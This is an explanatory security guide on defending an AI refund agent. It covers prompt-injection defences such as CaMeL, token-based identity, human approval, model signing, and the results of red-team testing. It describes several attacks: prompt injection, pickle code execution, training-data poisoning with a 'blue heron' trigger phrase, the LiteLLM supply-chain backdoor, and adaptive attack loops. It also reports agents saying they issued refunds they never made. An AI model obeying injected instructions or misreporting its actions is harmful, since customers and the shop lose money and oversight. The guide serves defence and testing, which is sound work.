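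CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers recorded two successful attacks in their own evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document requested, and the attacker controlled the document. CaMeL is not meant to prevent this, according to its developers. The other was a quirk of scoring. The agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

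Later reruns confirm CaMeL's security but show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. That version completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. This comparison comes from a competitor, and the adaptation may have made CaMeL perform worse. But Garby and colleagues also found a large loss when they ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks on. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

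Part of the loss comes from making the model plan before it has seen any data, and stronger models lose less this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures exclude the further loss that Garby and colleagues found. A more capable model probably can't avoid that further loss, because a task that requires the agent to act on untrusted data breaks the policy however well the model plans.

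The near-perfect security scores also need careful reading, because only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests really test the labels and policies. Garby and colleagues found that in the other 97, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan defeats nearly all of them. For example, an attacker can't steal money through an agent whose plan only summarises recent transactions.

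### Designs that build on CaMeL

Researchers have since found gaps in CaMeL and tried to close them. One, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "boundary laundering", appears when several agents work together. Suppose the shop used one agent to summarise emails and another to issue refunds. Each could run CaMeL correctly, but if the first sends its summary as an instruction, the second treats the customer's words as a trusted request.

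Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains something a tool returned. In tests on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded when agents ran CaMeL separately did so through boundary laundering.

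Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels miss some leaks. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" only if a customer's balance is below $1,000. If the variable doesn't change, anyone who can see it learns that the balance is at least $1,000. CaMeL doesn't label the variable in that case, because the line that would have changed it never ran. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, with a computer-checked proof that its labels don't have this flaw.

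Their agent can also mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted, but only through an explicit step that an auditor can find in the program. This restored much of the usefulness that CaMeL's policies lose. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks on those tasks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to mark data as trusted, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind.

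Another problem is that CaMeL may be halfway through a job when it detects that the next step breaks a rule. Nikolaou and colleagues address this with CaMeLoT, a system that examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the model, which can then repair the plan. For example, a company could require a check on returned goods before any refund. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to examine them, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

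Planning everything in advance is much harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. This is a good reason to give the refund agent a dedicated refund tool instead of letting it click through the shop's accounts software.

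All these designs depend on the planning model reading only trusted text. *PACE* (2026) is about systems where attackers may have written some of the descriptions that the planner reads. If the shop installs an outside parcel-tracking tool, for instance, the planner has to read that tool's description to use it. The team should therefore review such descriptions as carefully as code.

The most important result for the refund agent is that the labels couldn't stop one attack without also blocking honest tasks. An office assistant rarely pays because a document requests it, but every refund begins with an untrusted email requesting money, so labels alone can't separate honest requests from dishonest ones. The refund tool has to base its decision on facts that the customer didn't write, such as the price paid and the courier's delivery record.

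### Whose authority the agent uses

The refund tool can apply its rules only if it knows who is asking. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent much like the one in the May 2026 guidance. To save time, its makers let it use an existing account with broad permissions and credentials that rarely expire. When auditors find orders that broke company policy, nobody is responsible for the agent, and the records of what it did are scattered across chats and tool logs.

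The refund agent needs its own identity, separate from any employee's. That isn't enough by itself, because the agent serves thousands of customers and may be allowed to open any of their accounts over the course of a week. Each request should therefore identify both the agent and the customer it is serving. A refund could work like this:

1. The customer logs in. The login system issues a token, a digital pass that names the customer and the agent, allows only order lookups and refund requests, and expires after ten minutes.
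2. The agent software attaches the token to each tool request. The model never sees it, so no email can persuade the model to reveal it.
3. The refund tool checks that the token is genuine and current, that the order belongs to this customer, and that the total refunded on the order will stay within $50.
4. The tool pays the original card and records both identities.

As complete mediation requires, the tool repeats the checks for every request, even if it approved a similar one a minute earlier.

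Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If someone copies a permanent key from a badly protected log, the key works until the shop notices, which could take months. A ten-minute token is likely to be useless by the time a thief finds it. It offers less protection against an attacker who still controls the agent software and can keep using new tokens as customers log in.

The team can use existing open-source tools for all of this. SPIFFE is an open specification for giving each program an identity that other programs can verify, and SPIRE is open-source software that implements it with short-lived credentials. Cedar, which began at Amazon, is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. The shop could write a Cedar rule that lets the agent request a refund only if the amount is $50 or less and the order's owner is the logged-in customer. Cedar denies any request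 that no rule permits, and an auditor can read the rules without reading the agent's code. But these tools can't correct a bad decision. If the team typed $5,000 instead of $50, Cedar would let the agent request refunds of up to $5,000.

US guidance on agent identity is at an early stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how agents differ from other software and how a company might identify them. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The standards NIST is considering include SPIFFE and OAuth, which is a common way of giving one service limited access to another. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists several more.

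In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidance on protecting access tokens from attackers. On 27 October, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* as the second post in a NIST blog series. Because the tenets are in a blog post, a shop can use them when planning but can't ask a supplier to certify that it meets them.

NIST's project doesn't currently cover outside agents from untrusted sources. This may soon matter to the shop, because some customers will use their own AI agents to request refunds by email. Until there is a reliable way to identify those agents, the shop can treat their messages like any other email and require the customer to log in.

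The team can check the refund tool without trying to fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes tests that start from a compromised model, in which researchers insert the malicious tool request directly. The team could send the tool a request for $51, another for a stranger's order, and a third that repeats an earlier refund. If the tool refuses all three, those limits don't depend on how persuasive an email is.

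### When a person should approve

Refunds above $50 still go to an employee. The May 2026 guidance recommends this for high-impact actions because agents may behave unexpectedly. An employee may also notice things that no rule covers, such as five customers telling the same story in the same words.

CoSAI is more sceptical of approval as a general safeguard. It warns that constant approval requests slow the agent down and tire reviewers, until approval becomes "security theater". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

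Their worry seems justified in the case of the shop. Suppose the agent handles 100 refunds a day and, as in the threat model, one fraudulent request gets past the other defences every ten days. An employee who reviews every refund sees one fraud in 1,000 requests, so approving everything unread would be correct 99.9% of the time. Careful reviews, at four minutes each, would take nearly seven hours a day. If only 15 refunds a day exceed $50, reviewing just those takes one hour, and each mistake the employee prevents saves more money.

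There is little evidence on how well people do this job, and both sides are more confident than it warrants. CoSAI appeals to experience and gives no figures. Some experiments suggest that approval can restore usefulness. Garby and colleagues describe TypeGuard, a system with policies similar to CaMeL's, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers suggest asking the user to confirm actions that the policies would otherwise block. RTBAS, another defence, already asks the user when its automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe, according to *PACE*. But these benchmarks measure whether agents complete tasks and resist attacks, not whether an employee still reads requests carefully after seeing two hundred of them.

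Even a careful reviewer can check only what is visible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that attackers could hide stolen data in an email using characters that don't appear on screen. They also expect reviewing by voice to be much harder than reviewing on a desktop. Similarly, if the refund agent writes a summary for the employee, the summary may repeat whatever the attacker put in the email. The approval screen should instead take the price, delivery date and previous refunds directly from the shop's records, and show the customer's message separately.

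The agencies ask for approval of high-impact actions, and CoSAI would reserve human intervention for high-risk or unusual ones, so in practice they disagree mainly about which actions need a person's approval. The shop can adjust this as it learns. It could occasionally add a false refund request to the queue and see whether anyone refuses it. If employees keep approving these requests, the shop should send them fewer cases or tighten the rules in the refund tool, since they would probably approve the false requests at another approval step too.

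## Checking where models, data and code come from

The refund tool's $50 limit protects the shop only if the shop is running the code its team reviewed. An AI system's models, data and much of its code come from outside suppliers, any of whom could pass on something harmful without knowing it. ETSI's supply-chain principle and CoSAI's supply-chain workstream both address this risk, but many of the working tools come from other open-source projects.

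Suppose the shop rents the model that writes its replies, and downloads a small open-weight model to read emails and fill in the refund form. Its outside components might then include these:

| Component | The shop's example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model that fills in the form | Poisoned training data gave it hidden behaviour, or its file runs a program when loaded |
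| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that tunes the model to retail email | The same risks, often from a less well-known publisher |
| Dataset | Sample refund emails for retraining | Someone planted examples that teach the model to accept false claims |
| Library | Software that connects the agent to the rented model | A new release contains malware |
| Tool | A program that checks postal addresses | Its description contains instructions aimed at the model |
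| Connector | A link to the courier's tracking service | An attacker takes over the courier's system |

All of these except the connector arrive as files, which the shop can check before using them. The courier can change its service overnight without sending the shop anything, so the best protection against that is still the threat model's separate account, which has no access to refunds.

### Model files that run programs

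Many developers save models in pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python carries them out when it loads the file.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. One instruction in the file imports a function that passes commands to the operating system, and another calls that function with a command the attacker chose. The command, which might copy the shop's passwords to another computer, runs while the file is loading, before the model has read any emails.

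The Safetensors format stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The file contains no instructions for importing or calling functions, so this attack cannot work. Like parameterised queries, the format removes a whole class of attack. GGUF, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers, also holds only data. Neither format protects against a model that behaves badly once it is running.

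Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of the 10,023 popular repositories they examined, all created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. Some came from major organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. A company could therefore refuse every pickle file and still choose from about 90% of popular new repositories.

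Very few of these files seem to be malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a system that loaded and ran 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about one in 3,400. Some of those 23 may be harmless, and the system may have missed well-hidden attacks.

Malicious files are so rare that a scanner that inspects files before loading needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The sample was unusual because it included only files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" or had no scan result for. All 21 of the files labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless models on a benchmark they built themselves. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, even that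 rate means about 24 false alarms for every malicious file.

Scanners also differ in how often they reach a verdict at all. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners on artificial files, counting renamed copies of a file as one file.

| Scanner | Malicious files detected, of 70 | Harmless files flagged, of 65 | No verdict, of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
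| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only half the files. If the shop's software treated "no verdict" as "safe", it would let in 48 of the 70 malicious files. ModelAudit would block all 70, but it would also block nearly all the harmless files. Whether these count as false alarms depends partly on the definition, because the harmless files it flagged used features that can run code, and a cautious scanner might reasonably flag those.

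Hugging Face has mistakenly labelled files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. This happened with malicious test files that researchers uploaded in the Skops format, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

Developers can also use a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only approved functions. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation. For the shop, the simplest rule is to accept only safetensors files and look for another model if a publisher doesn't offer that format.

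### How model signing works

A safe format doesn't show who made the file. The shop could record the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and check it each time the model loads. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the shop recorded the hash, not that the shop had the right file to begin with.

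A signature from the publisher fills this gap. In June 2025, engineers from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA described a common format for signing models, which they developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
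2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
4. The publisher releases the signature alongside the model, whose files stay exactly as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the shop's software hashes the files it downloaded, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature.

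A publisher who signs with a long-lived private key has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free open-source signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to an account the publisher already has. The publisher signs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, after which the publisher can throw the key away.

Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log. The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the shop can still check it a year later. A company can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

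The shop has to configure its software to accept only the expected signer's signature. Anyone with an email account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an attacker can easily produce a valid signature under a name other than the expected signer's.

### One model altered, one poisoned

Suppose the publisher of the form-filling model signs it on Monday. On Wednesday, an attacker breaks into the download site and changes the weights. The altered model enters "parcel never arrived" as the refund reason whenever an email contains the words "blue heron".

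The shop downloads the model on Thursday, but its software won't load it because the hash of the weights doesn't match the one in the manifest. The attacker could have put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature wouldn't match the changed manifest. Signing the new manifest wouldn't help either, because the signature would carry the attacker's identity instead of the publisher's. To get past the check, the attacker has to steal the publisher's key or take over the account the publisher signs with.

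The attacker could instead have started a year earlier by posting documents online that teach a model the same response to "blue heron". If the publisher collected them with the rest of its training data, then trained and signed the model without noticing anything wrong, every hash would match and the signature would be genuine. The shop's check would pass, but the model would still give the attacker's response to "blue heron".

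An attacker may need few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 in the training data were enough. The number stayed roughly the same as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and the training data from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

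If each document had 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up only about one millionth of the largest dataset in the study, so a publisher is unlikely to find them by reading samples. Earlier research had assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. Teaching a model to enter a particular false reason on a refund form might take more documents, and later training might remove the behaviour. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones. But the shop's form-filling model could easily be within the range of sizes tested. Souly and colleagues also saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a task.

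More recent work concerns files other than the weights. A model usually comes with a template that arranges the instructions and the user's message before the model reads them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that uses such files and notes that publishers often sign only the weights. Signing the whole folder and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack, unless the template was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

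The shop has to rely on testing to catch poisoned models and on limiting the damage they can do. The refund tool already helps limit the damage by checking any claim that a parcel never arrived against the courier's record before paying.

### When the shop runs a different file

The publisher may have signed a version of the model that is too big for the shop's computer. People often download a quantized copy instead, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. These copies usually come from someone other than the publisher, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover them.

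The person who made the copy could sign it, but that wouldn't show that it came from the signed original. One way to check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. All of them omitted the software environment that produced the file, and GGUF has no field for it.

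This is mostly a record-keeping problem. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. The shop can avoid the problem by checking the original's signature, making its own smaller copy, and signing that copy.

### Whether anyone signs or checks

Few publishers seem to sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signatures on about 2 million changes to Hugging Face repositories in 2023. Only 0.1% had one, and fewer than a quarter of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a site for Java libraries that requires signing, the signing rate was 97.1%. But 24% of the signatures there were invalid, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as expiry. Short-lived keys avoid most of these problems.

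The 2023 figures predate the OpenSSF format, and evidence of the format's use is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the format to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. But the page for *modelvet*, a small tool for checking downloads, calls model signing "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", which is one developer's impression but fits the earlier count.

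Sites could quickly increase the number of signed models by signing every model when someone uploads it, as Sigstore suggests for models that arrive unsigned. The site's signature would show that the file hadn't changed since the upload. It would give less assurance than the publisher's own signature, because the site would also sign a model uploaded by someone using a stolen password.

Signatures are also useless if nobody checks them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) examined how AI coding assistants, including three frontier models, chose and installed research software. In 2,114 trials, the assistants opened the signatures or similar records 16 times and never verified one. The most expensive hosted model cost 70 times as much as the cheapest and did no better. If the shop's developers use such an assistant, they should make the installation software check signatures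 automatically instead of relying on the assistant.

Verifying a model's files can add very little delay if it is done during the download. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. KServe often downloads a model again each time it starts another copy, without verifying it. Kliukovkin found that hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing them afterwards added up to 53%. He has proposed building signature checks into KServe's download step, but the proposal is still under review.

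The checking software can also have flaws. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found that Sigstore accepted an unusual public key for which one fixed signature is valid for any file. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an attacker who stole a single sign-in token could combine this flaw with a weakness in how Sigstore handled timestamps to forge the victim's signature indefinitely, despite the ten-minute limit on certificates. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw, and Chainguard made it public on 3 December. The shop needs to keep its signing and checking software as up to date as the rest of the system.

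### Recording how software was built

The shop also wants to know whether each library package it installs matches the public source code. Someone could keep the public code clean and add malware while building the package. That person may even be a trusted maintainer, as happened with the XZ compression library in 2024.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for recording how a package was built. The record names the service that built it, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the other packages it used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). SLSA's current build levels set increasingly strict rules for producing this record:

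| Build level | What the developer does | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Publishes a record of the build | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that signs the record | Someone changing the package after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Someone tampering during the build |

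Descriptions that use an earlier scale can be confusing. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), for example, uses one that went up to level 4, which required a second person to review changes.

The level describes how well the build was protected. A Level 3 build could still contain a backdoor that a maintainer had openly added to the source code. For a model, a similar record would list the training program, its settings, the starting model and a hash of each dataset. This could help the shop find out whether its model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. Sigstore describes this kind of provenance for models as a future step.

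Ordinary software is further along. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, now adds SLSA records by default when developers use a method called trusted publishing. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, has its own signed record, which identifies the service that uploaded the file but doesn't describe the build. Nesbitt also cites research on 1,523 GitHub discussions about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to using it were complicated setup and unclear communication.

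### Bills of materials for AI

If a component turns out to be dangerous, the shop has to find out quickly whether it uses that component. A bill of materials makes this a simple search. It might list each component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash, as well as the training datasets and known limits of each model.

The two main formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, and CycloneDX, which OWASP introduced. Both are international standards and do much the same job, so the shop can choose whichever its customers and tools already use. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that existing software standards don't capture everything in an AI system, though both formats have started to add fields for AI.

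AI bills of materials often have empty fields. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate them for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. About 73% listed a licence and 39% named a dataset. The section covering matters such as limitations and safety risks was, on average, only 19.5% complete.

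Even 54 is a little too high, because a fifth of the points are for basic fields, such as the format's version number, that every file had. Erfan and colleagues also measured only whether information was present, so a publisher that named the wrong dataset could score as well as one that named the right one. Checking accuracy would require comparing the list with the data used in training, which many publishers don't release. The study also measures how much publishers disclose, not how many of them publish a bill of materials, because a tool generated these files from public pages.

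The shop should therefore treat a supplier's bill of materials as claims. It can verify names, versions and hashes itself, but it has to ask for evidence about the training data or accept the uncertainty.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies. The shop's agent might use it to reach the rented model. In March 2026, attackers calling themselves TeamPCP put malware into two releases of LiteLLM. The library had about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

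The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for vulnerabilities as part of their build process. On 19 March, TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. It also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub component, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, so developers who thought they were using an older version could get the malicious one.

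According to Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP Attack day 6 Backdoors LiteLLM*, the Trivy scanner almost certainly stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token when it ran in LiteLLM's build process. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean. The malware collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers, and installed a backdoor. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the project about three hours after the first upload.

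Trusted publishing is the control that would most directly have stopped this. Instead of storing a token that works for months, the build service proves its identity to PyPI and gets a credential that soon expires. There would have been no permanent token for Trivy to steal. The developers would also have had to run the scanner separately from the publishing step, since malware inside that step could request a credential and publish at once. Something similar happened to Ultralytics, an AI image-recognition library, in December 2024. Nesbitt explains that its first malicious releases came from the project's own build process and had valid records, while the attackers uploaded later ones with a stolen token and without records.

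Switching might have taken some work. BoostSecurity links the theft to a build process on CircleCI, which isn't on Nesbitt's list of services that PyPI supports for trusted publishing. LiteLLM's developers could also have set their build process to accept only a Trivy version with a particular hash. Unlike a version tag, a hash can't be moved to different code.

A signature from PyPI wouldn't have helped the shop, since a package uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as any other. A rule against installing packages without a publishing record could have worked, but only if LiteLLM's genuine releases normally had one. The shop's easiest protection would have been to pin the exact version and hash of every library and wait a few days before accepting updates. PyPI would have removed the malicious versions long before the shop tried to install them. Waiting would also delay urgent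 security fixes, so the team would need a way to let those through sooner.

If the shop had installed one of the two versions anyway, its bill of materials would have shown which computers were affected, and the team would have had to replace every password and key on them. The payment provider's key shouldn't be on those computers, because only the refund tool needs it and that tool can run on a separate machine. If the agent's computer did hold the key, the thieves could send payments directly, bypassing the refund tool's $50 limit.

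## Testing before release and judging whether the tests are enough

The shop's team has built its agent from components it has checked, but nobody has tried to attack the finished system. ETSI requires the developer to test the system's security before releasing it, and the shop, as operator, to test it again with the developer's support before putting it to work. ETSI sets no pass mark for either test, so the team has to decide what to test and how much testing is enough.

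### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests come first, because fixing the faults they find may change the system that the later tests examine.

1. *Ordinary security tests of the code.* Scanners look for known flaws in the shop's code and libraries. The team fuzzes the refund tool and tries SQL injection on the login page.
2. *Checks on each design limit.* The team goes through the threat model and tries to break every control directly. For the refund limit, it adds two cases to the requests it planned at the design stage: a refund of minus $20, and two $30 requests for the same order at the same moment. If the tool checks both before recording either, the shop pays $60.
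3. *Attack simulation against the whole system.* Testers attack a complete copy of the system that has invented customers and can't move real money. They hide instructions in delivery notes and courier updates as well as emails. They send ordinary emails too, because an agent that refused every refund would pass every attack test.
4. *Independent review.* Someone who didn't build the agent reads the design and attacks the system again. ETSI only recommends this, along with asking developers to share their own test findings with the shop.
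5. *A written decision to release.* A named person compares the results with limits that the team set before testing began.

The team can usually check whether the refund tool's limit holds by reading the code carefully and sending a few well-chosen requests. Timing faults are an exception, so the team should repeat the double request many times. The language model is harder to test because attackers can word a request in endless ways and the team can try only a sample of them.

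### What the open tools automate

Several free tools can send that sample and record what happens. garak is a scanner with more than 190 probes, prepared tests for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leakage. It works on a bare model or on a full application with tools. As NVIDIA's *Vulnerability scanning* explains, a person chooses the target, the probes and the detectors, which check whether each attack worked. garak can quickly find familiar weaknesses, but the shop would have to write its own detector for a refund that breaks its rules.

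Microsoft's PyRIT is better suited to attacks that develop over several messages. It can rewrite an attack in different forms, send it, and have another model score the response. The consultancy Rubinlake says in its review, *PyRIT*, that these scores vary between runs and include false positives that somebody has to check. Choosing the goals and the scoring method also takes security expertise. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it wrote that automation doesn't replace manual probing.

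Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests "model-mediated behaviors". An agent's words aren't enough evidence of what it did, because it may write "I have refunded you" without calling the refund tool, or issue a refund without mentioning it. The shop should therefore count successes by checking the test payment account.

Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework for building such a test. The team supplies the emails, the agent and a scoring program, which in this case would read the payment account. Inspect runs every case and keeps the logs, but it can't assess the quality of the emails.

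NIST's Dioptra is a testbed for comparing models, attacks and defences. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design in which researchers can swap one part and keep the rest. This helps them find out which attacks harm a model's performance and which defences help. Dioptra is probably more useful to the company that makes the shop's form-filling model than to the shop.

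### How much a clean result shows

Under its earlier plan, the shop would send 50 emails with hidden instructions and refuse to launch if any produced an unauthorised refund. Even if none did, the shop couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that nearly 6% of such emails would work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 50 attempts, this chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches 5.8%.

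A test of 300 attempts is more useful. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, so a test with no successes supports a rate below about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this upper limit approximately. Supporting a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest rate the test can't rule out | Chance that 200 attacks at that rate include a success |
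|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The threat model assumed that 1% of fraudulent emails would succeed. The shop needs to test at least 300 hostile emails to support that assumption, six times as many as it planned. Even then, a fraud group that sends 200 emails could have an 87% chance of at least one false refund.

These figures also depend on the attempts being independent. If the team writes 30 emails and sends each one ten times, it gets 300 results but learns little about a thirty-first email. The emails must also resemble what attackers will send, and attackers change their emails as they learn. If the agent answers a failed attempt with "we can only refund parcels more than ten days late", the next email will say that the parcel is eleven days late. This raises the chance of success, which the formula treats as constant. Copies of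 a message that has already worked aren't independent attempts either.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The likely reason is that some test scenarios were much harder to break than others, so extra attempts at those achieved little.

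The shop could measure persistence directly instead of guessing by giving testers 100 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, letting them read every reply, and reporting how many scenarios they broke.

### The Attacker Moves Second

The best-known evidence that learning matters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and attacked 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's own safety rules. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

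All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- calculating from the model's internals which words to change
- training an attacking model by trial and error
- having a model rewrite the most promising attempts
- holding a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes

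The researchers chose the attack methods they expected to work best against each defence. Against most of the 12 defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences that mark or repeat trusted text had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, but they let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The most resistant of the four filters the researchers tested still failed 71% of the time.

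Meta SecAlign shows how misleading fixed tests can be. It let through only about 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 96% of adapted attacks succeeded against it.

People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the tests, automated search broke 69% of the scenarios, while the contestants together broke all of them.

These numbers don't predict how often a customer would fool the shop's agent. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their automated attacks on filters could use the filter's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The shop's customers can't see any of this. But a fraud group doesn't need a 90% success rate, and the study gives good reason to distrust a near-zero score from a fixed test.

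All 12 defences also relied on a model to resist or recognise the attack. The study didn't test designs such as CaMeL that limit what a fooled model can do.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

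One test used 16 AI agents as attackers, working in eight teams that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The agents tried to make a model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, withstood the attack in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts but in only 66 after all 320.

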